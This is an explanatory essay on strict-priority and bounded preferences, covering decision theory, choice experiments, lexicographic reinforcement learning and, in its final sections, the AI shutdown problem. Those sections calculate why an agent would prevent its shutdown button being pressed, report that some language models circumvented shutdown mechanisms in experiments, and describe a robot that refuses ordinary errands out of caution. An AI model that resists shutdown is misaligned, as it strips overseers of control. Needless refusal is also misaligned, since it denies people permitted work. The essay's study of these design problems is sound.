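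This solves the technical problem but can lead to strange choices. Suppose you can cure your friend's headache either by driving to the pharmacy, which has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, or by giving her a pill from a pile in which one pill in a billion is poisonous. Smith's rule lets you ignore the accident but not the poison, so it favours the drive, although the drive is a hundred times more likely to kill someone. That seems wrong for an agent whose first priority is to prevent deaths. Smith also acknowledges that an outcome can be both abnormal and highly probable. He suggests a stricter standard when the stakes are high, but says the problem needs further work.

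### Extreme gambles on a single scale

Small probabilities also cause trouble for agents with no strict priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats both problems together, as cases where a tiny chance of something enormously important dominates a decision.

Suppose an agent's utility has no upper bound. Then for any certain gain s and any probability ε above zero, there is some prize worth more than s/ε, and the agent prefers a chance ε of that prize to the certain gain. If s = 100 and ε = 1 in a trillion, the prize must be worth more than 10¹⁴. An agent offered this gamble gives up the certain 100, even though the gamble will almost certainly yield nothing.

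In the St Petersburg game, which mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century, we toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this first happens on toss n, the prize is 2ⁿ. If utility equals the size of the prize, the game's expected utility is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. The agent would pay any finite price to play, though it has only a 1 in 512 chance of winning more than 1,000.

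Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of money rises with its logarithm. If we ignore the player's existing wealth, the game is then worth only as much as a certain 4. But this solution fails if the prizes grow fast enough. If the prize is e raised to the power 2ⁿ, its logarithm is 2ⁿ, and the expected utility is infinite again. In 1934, the mathematician Karl Menger, whose father Carl had proposed the hierarchy of needs, pointed out that we can construct such a game for any unbounded utility function. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out infinite expected utility unless utility also has an upper bound.

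If we extend the expected-utility rule to the St Petersburg game, the agent violates the Archimedean axiom. It prefers the game to a sure payoff of 4, and a sure 4 to a sure 2. But no gamble between the game and 2 is exactly as good as 4, because any gamble with a positive chance of playing the game has infinite expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows unbounded utility because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

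### Recklessness and timidity

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that it is hard to avoid extreme gambles without accepting something equally unattractive. Suppose an agent is certain to get a good prize, and we repeatedly offer it swaps that each reduce its chance of winning to 99% of what it was but make the prize much larger. Each swap looks reasonable if the new prize is large enough. But after 2,062 swaps, the agent has less than a one in a billion chance of winning anything.

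If the agent prefers the result of every swap and its preferences are transitive, it prefers this tiny chance to the original certainty. Beckstead and Thomas call such an agent reckless. They call it timid if at some stage it refuses a slightly lower chance of winning, however large the prize. An agent can avoid being either only if its preferences are intransitive.

An agent that ignores small probabilities is timid. It refuses the swap that lowers its chance of winning below the cut-off, because it gives the new prize no weight. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, it values the St Petersburg game at about 9. But that value depends on treating "first heads on toss n" as a single outcome for each n. Smith's standard of abnormality may not solve this problem, since a long run of tails from a fair coin seems to need no more explanation than any other sequence of the same length.

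### Bounded utility

An agent that can have enough of everything has bounded utility, which is another way to avoid recklessness. The bound is enough even if the agent is never satiated. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and the agent starts at 0, a chance ε of any prize adds at most ε to its expected utility. The agent therefore prefers a certain utility gain of s whenever ε is less than s.

An agent's utility can be bounded even if value is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utilitarian who thinks that one outcome has twice as much welfare as another need not assign it twice the utility. A bound need not change how the agent ranks outcomes that are certain, so it can express only the agent's attitude to risk.

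But the attitude is timid. The agent whose utility for x units of medicine is 1 − e^(−x) prefers a 95% chance of five units to a 94.05% chance of any amount, even a million units. The first option has an expected utility of 0.944, and the second can't exceed 0.9405.

Bounding the utility of bad outcomes is even worse. For example, an agent that values x deaths at −(1 − e^(−x)) prefers a 94.05% chance of a million deaths to a 95% chance of five.

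No value of k in the utility function 1 − e^(−x/k) prevents both extreme timidity and extreme gambling. With a large k, the agent becomes timid only when much larger amounts are at stake, but one certain unit is worth only about 1/k. The agent will therefore give up that unit for a slightly more than 1/k chance of a vast prize. If k is a billion, it will gamble at odds of nearly a billion to one.

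### Bounding only the lesser good

An advocate of strict priority needs a bound only on the lower good. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that someone who would always save a life before preventing any number of mild headaches can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory. A bound on the total badness of headaches is one way to make this possible. For example, let a death have a cost of 1, and let N headaches cost

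½ × N/(N + 1,000,000).

No number of headaches is as bad as half a death, so the agent always chooses headaches over a certain death, or over any risk of death above 50%. But one headache is about as bad as a 1 in 2 million risk of death, so if nobody else has a headache, the agent accepts a 1 in 10 million risk of death to drive to the pharmacy. To prevent a million headaches, it accepts a risk of up to 25%. The agent can make these choices without levels of utility or a cut-off below which it ignores risks.

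But the agent's choice now depends on how many strangers have headaches. If a billion other people have them, one more adds only about 1 in 2 trillion to the total disutility, and the drive is no longer worthwhile. It seems odd that the number of headaches in the world should affect whether the agent buys painkillers for a friend.

If we count only the headaches that the current choice affects, our verdict can depend on how we divide up the choices. Suppose each of two acts would prevent a billion headaches but carry a 40% risk of killing someone, with a different potential victim each time. Considered separately, each act prevents a harm of almost 0.5 and has an expected harm of 0.4, so both are worth doing. Considered together, they still prevent a harm of only about 0.5 but have an expected harm of 0.8, so doing both is not worthwhile.

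### A smoothed order of priority

The same idea gives a simple formula for any two wants. Let U measure the higher want and V the lower one, choose a positive number a, and maximise the expected value of

W = U + (a/2) × tanh(V).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises with V but stays between −1 and 1, so the second term always changes by less than a. An increase of a or more in expected U therefore outweighs any change in V, but a smaller increase might not.

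Suppose a is 1 and the agent must choose between a one-in-a-trillion chance of 1,000 units of U and a certain increase in V from 0 to 1. The chance of U adds 10⁻⁹ to expected W, while the increase in V adds about 0.38, so the agent chooses the increase in V. If U had strict priority, the agent would choose the chance of U instead.

The result depends on how much V the agent already has. Raising V from 11 to 12 adds only about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than the gamble adds, so U determines the choice. An agent with plenty of the lower good therefore behaves almost as if it had strict priorities.

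The value of *a* determines how much priority the higher want keeps. If *a* is very small, the lower want has almost no effect on choice, but if *a* is large, the lower want can outweigh substantial losses of *U*. Since *a* puts both wants on one scale, the agent has to judge how much the higher want matters relative to the whole range of the lower one, which is the kind of judgement that strict priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

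In the earlier example, an agent buys medicine, and each unit has a 1% chance of being a dud. Let U be 1 if the agent is cured and 0 if not, let V be a tenth of the amount of music it buys, and let a be 1. Four units of medicine and twelve of music give an expected W of 1.377. Five units of medicine and ten of music give 1.380, while six and eight give 1.332. The agent therefore buys one spare unit of medicine and spends the rest on music. It buys different bundles under other rules.

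| Rule | Purchase with 100 | Would it give up a certain cure for enough music? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure strictly first | (10, 0) | no |
| The same, but ignoring a risk of staying ill below 1 in 10,000 | (6, 8) | no |
| Smoothed order with a = 1 | (5, 10) | no |
| A cure is worth 100 units of music, with no bound on music | (5, 10) | yes |

The smoothed agent makes a sensible purchase without trading away a certain cure. It would, however, give up some chance of a cure in exchange for music. Because V can't be negative here, music can add at most 0.5 to W, so it can never outweigh a drop of 0.5 or more in the probability of a cure.

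Extreme gambles become attractive again if U has no upper bound. With a = 1, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion units of U adds 1 to expected W, which outweighs any possible gain in V. A large enough prize at the same odds would also outweigh a guaranteed gain in U. The agent that wants to be cured doesn't have this problem, because its U can't rise above 1.

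## Ignoring small differences

An agent can also let a lower want affect its choices by ignoring small differences on the higher one. Suppose the agent whose units of medicine each have a 1% chance of being a dud ignores any difference of up to 1 in 1,000 in its chance of a cure. Ten units of medicine give it the best chance, but five units fall short by 0.98 in 1,000. The agent therefore treats the two purchases as equally good on medicine, and buys five units of medicine and ten of music.

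An agent's slack is the largest difference it ignores. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience but knows that test scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer hires the candidate with the higher score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one. Slack also makes sense when the measurements are exact. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, point out that even a house buyer who puts price first would be unlikely to reject a house in a much better neighbourhood because it costs a few dollars more.

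### A cycle of three

Tversky calls the employer's rule a lexicographic semiorder. If the slack on the first criterion is s, the agent prefers x to y when

- x₁ exceeds y₁ by more than s, or
- x₁ and y₁ differ by at most s, and x₂ is greater than y₂.

Suppose the slack is one unit of medicine, so the agent ignores any difference in medicine of one unit or less. Consider the bundles A = (0, 2), B = (1, 1) and C = (2, 0), where the first number is the amount of medicine and the second is the amount of music. A and B differ by one unit of medicine, so the agent prefers A, which has more music. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But A and C differ by two units of medicine, so it prefers C to A, and its preferences form a cycle.

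The rule therefore violates transitivity, and the agent can't be a maximiser when all three bundles are available, because it prefers some other bundle to each of them. It has the same problem with 100 to spend at the usual prices. From any bundle with some medicine, it would rather give up a little medicine for more music. But once it reaches (0, 20), with no medicine left, it prefers (2, 16).

Rounding can restore transitivity. If the agent counts medicine in bands of two units and ranks bundles by band and then by music, no cycle can arise. But it then distinguishes 3.99 units from 4 but not 3.99 from 2. To ignore small differences wherever they occur, the agent has to accept that B can tie with both A and C on medicine even though A and C don't tie with each other.

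### Eliminating the options that fall short

Tversky's rule compares options two at a time. For larger menus, Manzini and Mariotti let the agent eliminate options in stages. The agent finds the best available value of the first criterion and discards every option that falls short of it by more than the slack. The agent then does the same to the remaining options using the second criterion, and continues through the criteria until one option remains.

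When choosing from A, B and C, the agent first discards A because it has two fewer units of medicine than C. B has more music than C, so the agent chooses B. Without C, the most medicine available is one unit, so the agent no longer discards A in the first stage. A has more music than B, so the agent chooses A.

This procedure always gives an answer here, but it violates the consistency condition that an agent who picks x will pick x again when other options are removed. The agent never chooses C from the full menu, but adding C switches the choice from A to B, so a shop could sell B rather than A by also displaying C.

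Manzini and Mariotti apply slack to every criterion, so in their version the bundles must also differ in music by more than the slack. The bundles (3, 14), (4, 12) and (5, 10) each cost 100. With a slack of one unit of each good, they meet this requirement and produce the same choices as A, B and C.

### Does slack expose the agent to loss?

With only two options on the menu, elimination and Tversky's rule agree, so a trader who offers one swap at a time can exploit either. Suppose the agent has (3, 14) and has slack only on medicine. The trader offers three swaps:

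1. (5, 9) for (3, 14). The agent accepts because it gains two units of medicine.
2. (4, 10) for (5, 9). The agent ignores the lost unit of medicine and accepts for the extra music.
3. (3, 11) for (4, 10). It accepts for the same reason.

The agent ends up with as much medicine as it started with and three fewer units of music. In the money pump against incomplete preferences, an agent could refuse a swap without acting against its preferences, but here the agent strictly prefers the result of each swap.

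An agent that uses elimination can protect itself by applying the procedure once, to all four bundles it could end up with. It discards the two with three units of medicine, chooses (4, 10) over (5, 9) because it has more music, and plans to stop after the second swap. It must then keep to the plan, because if it considers the third offer afresh, it compares only (4, 10) and (3, 11) and takes (3, 11). An agent can also avoid being exploited by this particular trader if it looks ahead. If it knows it would accept the third swap, it sees that the second leads to (3, 11), so it stops at (5, 9).

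Slack can also lead the agent to turn down free medicine. The agent regards (4, 12) and (4.9, 12) as tied on medicine, and they are equal on music, so it may choose the first and forgo 0.9 units of medicine. It can avoid this by comparing medicine again, without slack, when every criterion has produced a tie.

A more persistent drawback is that the agent always gives up as much medicine as the slack allows if it can get any music in return, no matter how much medicine it has. With 100 to spend, it could buy ten units of medicine, but with a slack of one unit, elimination leads it to buy (9, 2). With 200, it buys (19, 2). It buys two units of music however rich it becomes, while an agent with a threshold of four units of medicine would spend all its additional income on music.

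### What elimination rules out

Manzini and Mariotti prove that if the options are countable and the agent may use any number of criteria, elimination can explain every possible pattern of choices between pairs, including cycles. Choices from larger menus are more informative about whether the agent chooses by elimination.

The condition that elimination must satisfy is called Reducibility. It requires every collection of menus that still leaves some choice to make to have two options, x and y, that appear together on at least one menu, such that deleting y from any menu that also contains x doesn't change the choice. Only deletions that produce another menu in the collection count. In the example, x is C and y is A. B is still chosen after A is deleted from the full menu, and C is still chosen after A is deleted from {A, C}.

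Reducibility is necessary because of how the first criterion that eliminates anything from any menu in the collection works. It eliminates some option y because some x is better by more than the slack. At this stage, x also eliminates anything that y would, so y has no effect in any menu that contains x. Manzini and Mariotti prove that Reducibility is also sufficient for a finite set of options and choices from all its subsets. They find a suitable pair x and y, construct a criterion on which x is good, y is bad and everything else is neutral, set aside the menus containing both, and repeat.

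A diner fails the test if he chooses chicken over steak tartare and over frogs' legs, but chooses steak tartare when all three are on the menu. For him to reject chicken from the full menu, some criterion would have to eliminate it because of one of the other two dishes. But he chooses chicken when that dish is the only alternative, so an earlier criterion must eliminate that dish before it can rule out chicken. Elimination therefore can't explain his choices, even though he has a good reason for them.

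The proof also means that three grades (good, neutral and bad) are enough to reproduce any choices made by elimination from a finite set. In an earlier version of the paper, Manzini and Mariotti (2009) contrast this with a checklist of yes-or-no properties, like Mandler's criteria, where choices maximise a utility function under suitable conditions. The neutral grade allows choices to depart from standard rationality, because a neutral option neither beats a bad one nor loses to a good one. In the first example, A is bad on medicine, B is neutral and C is good.

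### Tversky's experiments

Tversky wanted to see whether he could reliably produce cycles in people's choices, not how common they are. He designed five gambles, *a* to *e*. Gamble *a* offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so *e* offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a sector of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Someone who ignored these small differences would choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but would choose *e* over *a* because the difference in probability was large enough to matter.

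Eight of the 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session mostly chose this way. Tversky tested those eight once a week for five weeks, which gave 20 choices from every pair. Six of them had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction, and the violation of transitivity was statistically significant for five of the six. One student said that he went by the payoff when the gambles were close and by the probability when they were far apart. When asked, he said he didn't think this could make his choices intransitive.

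In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 who seemed to ignore small differences in intellectual ability, estimated how large a difference each would ignore, and built a new set of applicants to suit each estimate. About 31% of the triples in their choices were intransitive. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 20%, and the semiorder predicted 30%. The instructions contributed to this pattern by telling the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. None of the students noticed the cycles. One student, after hearing the rule explained, called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

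### The re-test

Majority choices can form a cycle even if the chooser's ranking is transitive on every occasion. Suppose a student ranks three gambles *a*, *c*, *e* on a third of occasions, *c*, *e*, *a* on another third and *e*, *a*, *c* on the rest. He then chooses *a* over *c* two thirds of the time, and does the same for *c* over *e* and *e* over *a*. The combined choices of a group can also form a cycle if its members have different rankings.

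In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) looked at each person's whole pattern of choices and presented every pair twice to measure error. If someone makes a mistake on a pair with probability e, independently each time, the chance that the two answers differ is 2e(1 − e), whatever the person prefers. For example, if 32% of people switch, e is 0.2. An intransitive pattern may be a mistake, but this is much less likely if the same person repeats it.

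They gave Tversky's gambles to 417 college students, and versions with prizes 100 times as large to another 327. The table compares the first of Tversky's eight selected students with the 417, averaging over the order in which the gambles appeared.

| Pair | Tversky's first student chose the larger prize | The 417 students chose the larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | 75% | 29% |
| *b* or *c* | 85% | 30% |
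| *c* or *d* | 80% | 25% |
| *d* or *e* | 85% | 35% |
| *a* or *e* | 15% | 14% |

Most of the 417 participants in the first group preferred the gamble with the better chance of winning, even when the two gambles were adjacent. Only five of them repeated the predicted cycle among *a*, *c* and *e*, as did one of the 327 in the second group. After allowing for error, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimate that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second had truly intransitive preferences over those three gambles, counting cycles in both directions.

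Tversky's preselection explains only part of the gap between his results and those of the re-test. When he tried the same gambles on 36 new students without selecting them, 13 met his criterion for a cycle. Three other early studies that Birnbaum and Gutierrez reviewed classified between a third and a half of their participants as intransitive. In the re-test, fewer than 10% of the students were intransitive by Tversky's criterion. But the re-test gave the chances of winning as numbers, while Tversky showed them on discs, which may have made students overlook differences they would have cared about. Birnbaum and Gutierrez therefore ran a second experiment with pie charts. Cycles were slightly more common when the charts had no numbers, but still rare. Well-chosen options can lead some people into cycles, but the results with these gambles give little reason to think that most people choose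 between risks by a lexicographic semiorder.

### The priority heuristic

That conclusion matters for a theory that Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006. According to their priority heuristic, people choose between two simple gambles for a single reason, which they find by going through a fixed list:

1. Compare the lowest payoffs. If they differ by at least 10% of the largest payoff in either gamble, choose the gamble with the higher one.
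2. Otherwise compare the probabilities. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the better chance.
3. Otherwise choose the gamble with the largest prize.

Brandstätter and colleagues found that the heuristic reproduced the majority choices in several published studies, including Tversky's. They argued that it described some of these data better than theories in which people weight payoffs by probability.

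All of Tversky's gambles have a lowest payoff of zero, so the heuristic moves to its second step, which compares the chances of winning. These differ by about 4 or 8 percentage points for gambles one or two places apart, which the heuristic ignores, and by more than its 10-point threshold for those further apart. It therefore predicts that people will choose the larger prize in seven of the ten pairs and the better chance in three. In the re-test, the majority chose the better chance in all ten.

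A different test doesn't involve cycles. Suppose you choose between these gambles, first with p = 5% and then with p = 95%:

- Risky: $7.25 with probability p, otherwise $1.25.
- Safe: $4.25 with probability p, otherwise $3.25.

Since p is the same for both gambles, changing it gives people no reason to change their choice if they compare one feature at a time, but it can if they weigh payoffs by probabilities. When p is 5%, the average payoff is $1.55 for the risky gamble and $3.30 for the safe one. When p is 95%, the averages are $6.95 and $4.20. Birnbaum and Gutierrez report that even among the few participants who seemed intransitive, most showed this interaction between probabilities and prizes.

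Birnbaum (2010) reports four more studies. Most people's responses to payoffs depended on the probabilities, and most people combined features, so that two differences, each too small to decide a choice alone, could together reverse it. No lexicographic semiorder allows either of these patterns. The heuristic's success with majority choices is weak evidence against these results, because a rule can predict what most people choose without describing how any of them choose. But all these tests use small gambles between sums of money, where combining the features is fairly easy, so they are weaker evidence about choices between goods with many features.

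### Computers and smartphones

Lexicographic rules do better in studies of consumer products. In the notebook study mentioned earlier, Kohli and Jedidi asked 69 MBA students to rate 16 hypothetical computers that differed in price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard drive. Two thirds of them, 46 students, followed some lexicographic rule. The largest group, 28 students, treated some levels of an attribute as equivalent. Of these, 17 made no distinction between 64 and 96 megabytes of memory, and 22 made none between Dell and Compaq.

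For the 46 students, the lexicographic rules predicted the ranking of a computer left out of the analysis about as well as a weighted sum of the features did. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.78 for the lexicographic rules and 0.77 for the weighted sum. Kohli and Jedidi also report a 2007 study by Yee and colleagues in which about two thirds of participants used lexicographic rules to evaluate smartphones.

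The count of 46 depends on how the study handles close results. A student counted as lexicographic unless the weighted sum fitted significantly better. Because each student rated only 16 computers, the test could easily miss a modest willingness to trade features off.

### Why a good fit does not show a refusal to trade

Even a perfect fit would not show that a student refuses to trade one feature for another, because a weighted sum with large enough weights can produce the same ranking.

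The computers in Kohli and Jedidi's study had processors of 266 or 300 megahertz and cost between $1,999 and $2,895. Suppose a student cares only about speed and price, and would pay up to $1,000 more for the faster processor. The prices differ by at most $896, so he ranks every fast computer above every slow one and uses price only to break ties. He appears to give speed strict priority, but he would choose a slow computer if it were more than $1,000 cheaper than a fast one. Kohli and Jedidi note that the order of features depends on the range of levels offered. If some prices were absurdly high, students might rank those computers last regardless of their other features.

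Cycles don't imply a refusal to trade either. In Tversky's additive difference model, the agent compares options one feature at a time, gives each difference a value and adds the values. The agent ignores no difference, and a large enough advantage on one feature can make up for a disadvantage on another. Suppose a difference of d units of medicine counts for d² and a difference of d units of music counts for 1.5d. For A = (0, 2), B = (1, 1) and C = (2, 0), the agent prefers A to B because 1.5 outweighs 1, and B to C for the same reason. But it prefers C to A because 4 outweighs 3. This agent has the same cycle as the agent with slack, although it would give up two units of medicine for three of music. Tversky proves that with three or more features, the model guarantees transitivity only if, on every feature, the value of a difference is proportional to its size.

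Choices can refute a strict order of priority more easily than they can establish one. If the student accepts the slow computer at $1,001 less, speed doesn't have strict priority for him. If he refuses, the faster processor is worth at least that much to him, but a larger discount might still change his mind.

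## Ordered and satiable goals in artificial agents

The designers of an artificial agent can try to choose its preferences, whereas economists have to infer a shopper's. If the designers want safety to come before everything else, they can write that order into the agent's goal. An artificial agent usually makes a long series of choices, each affecting its later options, so its priorities have to apply to whole courses of action.

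### Priorities over a sequence of decisions

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the two together determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent also receives a numerical reward and tries to maximise the expected total of its rewards, often giving later rewards less weight. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from experience.

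Shakerinava and colleagues replace the single reward with a list of rewards, which the agent compares lexicographically. They begin with preferences over sequences of events and add one axiom, memorylessness, to the ones Hausner used. Under this axiom, an event that has already happened either leaves the agent's ranking of possible futures unchanged or makes all futures equally good, as when a disaster ends everything. With two levels, the utility of an event followed by a future τ is then

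u₁ = r₁ + a × u₁(τ)

u₂ = r₂ + c × u₁(τ) + b × u₂(τ).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the event's rewards, and a and b are positive multipliers that work like discount factors, except that all the multipliers are zero for an event that makes the future irrelevant. The first level of the future can affect the second level of the total, but the second level of the future can't affect the first level of the total.

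If there is a single infinitely bad outcome, which we can call a disaster, the equations simplify. For any event that doesn't end the sequence, r₁ is 0, a is 1 and c equals r₂. Suppose the future has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise brings a utility of 20, so its expected utility is (−0.1, 18). If the agent first collects a reward of 5, and b is 1, the total is (−0.1, 22.5). The reward adds only 4.5 because there is a 10% chance that a later disaster will cancel it.

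Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has four steps to move around a small map, where leaving certain states carries a 10% risk of disaster. From one starting point, the route to the high rewards is riskier than the alternative, so the agent gives them up. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes for the rewards. The lower-priority goal matters here because a small map with a few fixed risks produces exact ties in risk.

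### One policy for every starting point

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is best from every starting state and never needs to randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for lexicographic rewards. We first find the actions in each state that are best at the first level and delete the others. Every remaining policy is equally good at the first level, so we can repeat the process at the second level and continue down the list.

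Constrained problems, in which the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on its expected total risk, can lack such a policy. Suppose a delivery robot may run a total accident risk of at most 2%, and at a junction it can take a short route with a 2% risk or a long route with none. If it starts at the junction, it should take the short route. But if it must first cross a road with a 1% risk, always taking the short route would bring its total risk to almost 3%. It does best by choosing the short route at random about half the time. The best choice at the junction therefore depends on where the robot started. A robot that put safety strictly first would take the long route in both cases. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to constrained problems' violation of independence.

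The proof assumes that the multipliers a and b are less than 1, but a is exactly 1 in the paper's model of a single disaster. This doesn't matter when the number of steps is fixed, because the agent can work backwards from the last one, but it can matter a great deal for other goals when there is no deadline. Suppose an agent's first priority is to visit a clinic at some point, and its second is to listen to music at home. If a is 1, going tomorrow satisfies the first priority as well as going today, and staying at home adds another day of music. The same is true every day, so the agent never goes. If a is 0.99, any delay makes the agent worse off on its first priority, so it goes immediately.

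### Priority, constraint and penalty

Shakerinava and colleagues also compare three ways to make an agent avoid an unsafe region on its way to a target. The agent can put the distance it travels inside the region strictly first and the length of the path second. It can take the shortest path that satisfies a limit on unsafe distance. Or it can add a penalty for each unit of unsafe distance and minimise the total. Suppose there are three routes:

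| Route | Total length | Unsafe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 10 | 6 |
| Across a corner | 12 | 1 |
| Around | 14 | 0 |

An agent that gives safety strict priority goes around. An agent with a limit on unsafe distance goes around if the limit is below 1, across the corner if it is at least 1 but below 6, and straight through if it is 6 or more. An agent with a penalty goes around if the penalty is above 2 per unit, across the corner if it is between 0.4 and 2, and straight through if it is below 0.4. So a suitable limit or penalty produces the same choice as strict priority on this map, but may no longer match it if the map changes.

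| Map | Safety strictly first | Unsafe distance limited to 0 | Penalty of 3 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | around | around | around |
| The way around is 100 long | around | around | corner |
| The way around is closed | corner | no permitted route | corner |
| The way around is closed, but a new route is 100 long with 0.9 unsafe | new route | no permitted route | corner |

The strict order always determines a choice, but on the last map it makes the agent travel an extra 88 units of distance to avoid a tenth of a unit of danger. The penalty avoids that detour, but its designer has to choose a number that will still be sensible on unseen maps.

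### Learning with priorities

Reinforcement learning with ranked objectives goes back at least to 1998, when Zoltán Gábor and colleagues used it with thresholds. An agent that learns from experience can only estimate how good each action is, and two estimates almost never tie exactly. Without some tolerance for small differences, the top objective would decide nearly every choice, often because of estimation errors.

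In 2015 Kyle Wray and colleagues used slack instead of thresholds. They proved that their planning method converges if each objective has some slack, according to Shakerinava and colleagues. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues developed a family of learning algorithms. Some estimate the value of actions, and others adjust the policy directly.

Slack can accumulate over a sequence of decisions. If the agent discounts each step by 0.99 and may give up 0.01 of first-level value at every step, it could lose up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 in total. To limit the total loss to 0.01, a designer has to set the slack at each step to 0.0001.

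Yang, Liu and colleagues' *LexiSafe* (2026) applies priorities to learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the agent needn't try dangerous actions to learn about them. The method first trains the agent to minimise expected safety costs while staying close to the recorded behaviour. It then retrains the agent to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost within a budget. A penalty on cost rises whenever the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. A second version handles several costs, so that a car could put avoiding collisions before obeying traffic rules, and both before comfort. Yang and colleagues report fewer safety violations and better performance than constrained methods on benchmark tasks.

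They call safety a non-negotiable priority, but the second stage treats any cost within the budget as good enough, so safety is a goal that the agent can satisfy. In that stage, the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on expected cost. This is a constrained problem, with the same dependence on starting points as the delivery robot's. The penalty also has to adjust well enough to stop the agent from unlearning its caution as it seeks more reward.

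Priorities can sometimes make learning more efficient. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, and its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best one. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) compares a lexicographic method with one that combines m objectives into a single score. When a parameter describing the trade-off between objectives is zero, the lexicographic method's guaranteed limit on regret contains a factor of √m instead of m, or 3 instead of 9 for nine objectives. The parameter doesn't affect the guarantee for the top objective.

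Not every reward that researchers call lexicographic gives strict priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains a language model to propose research ideas, scoring them on nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary, including feasibility and grounding, and four are secondary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. An idea that meets all nine therefore gets 5, while one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary ones gets 7. The secondary criteria count only when an idea meets fewer than four primary ones, which is the reverse of an order of priority. Awarding five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary criterion would fix this, because the secondary criteria could add at most four points.

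### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Researchers have proposed strict priority as a way to make agents accept being switched off. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, states Thornley's main result formally.

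The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it interferes to prevent one and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent expects a utility of 10 if it continues and 6 if it shuts down, its options are worth:

- 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 for leaving the button alone
- 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 for preventing a press
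- 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 for causing one

The agent therefore prevents the button from being pressed. If it preferred the result of shutting down, it would try to cause a press. Thornley's proof doesn't require a utility function. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers higher chances of better results, and that it is indifferent to shifts of probability between equally good results. It also assumes that the agent plans by working backwards from its later choices and has no preference about interfering with the button for its own sake.

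Thornley adds that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one result to the other. Exact indifference would remove the incentive to interfere, but any small improvement to one result would restore it.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop if asked. The request may be evidence that continuing would be harmful, or the agent may care about respecting requests. In the second case, the agent cares whether it interfered, which contradicts Thornley's last assumption. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to interfering. Thorstad thinks this difficulty matters only if the agent would otherwise ignore an urgent warning, and that claim needs a separate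 argument. Some language models have circumvented shutdown mechanisms in experiments, but Thorstad thinks the evidence is too limited to predict what a model would do if continuing risked a catastrophe.

### Obedience as the top priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that obeying a shutdown instruction needs strict priority over the agent's other tasks. They assume that the value of shutting down or staying on doesn't depend on how the tasks go, and vice versa. The utilities then add up:

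utility = value of shutting down or staying on + value of the tasks.

If the value of shutting down is fixed, the agent will always favour the same option, whatever anyone tells it. So the first term must depend on the instruction. It could reward the agent for shutting down or staying on as instructed.

Suppose the bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction is 25 and each task is worth at most 10. An agent with two tasks left could gain at most 20 by disobeying, so it obeys. With three tasks left it could gain 30, so it might not. Since the number of tasks can grow, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus wouldn't work either, because every obedient option would have infinite utility, whether the work was good or bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank options first by obedience and then by the total value of the tasks.

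Their argument works only if the value of the tasks has no upper limit. If all the tasks together could never be worth more than 100, a bonus of 101 for obedience would make the agent obey in every choice between certain outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent with that bonus would still accept a small enough chance of disobeying in return for better work. A strict ordering of goals forbids this, which can make the agent useless. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above all its tasks and refuses to drive out for coffee, because any drive might kill someone.

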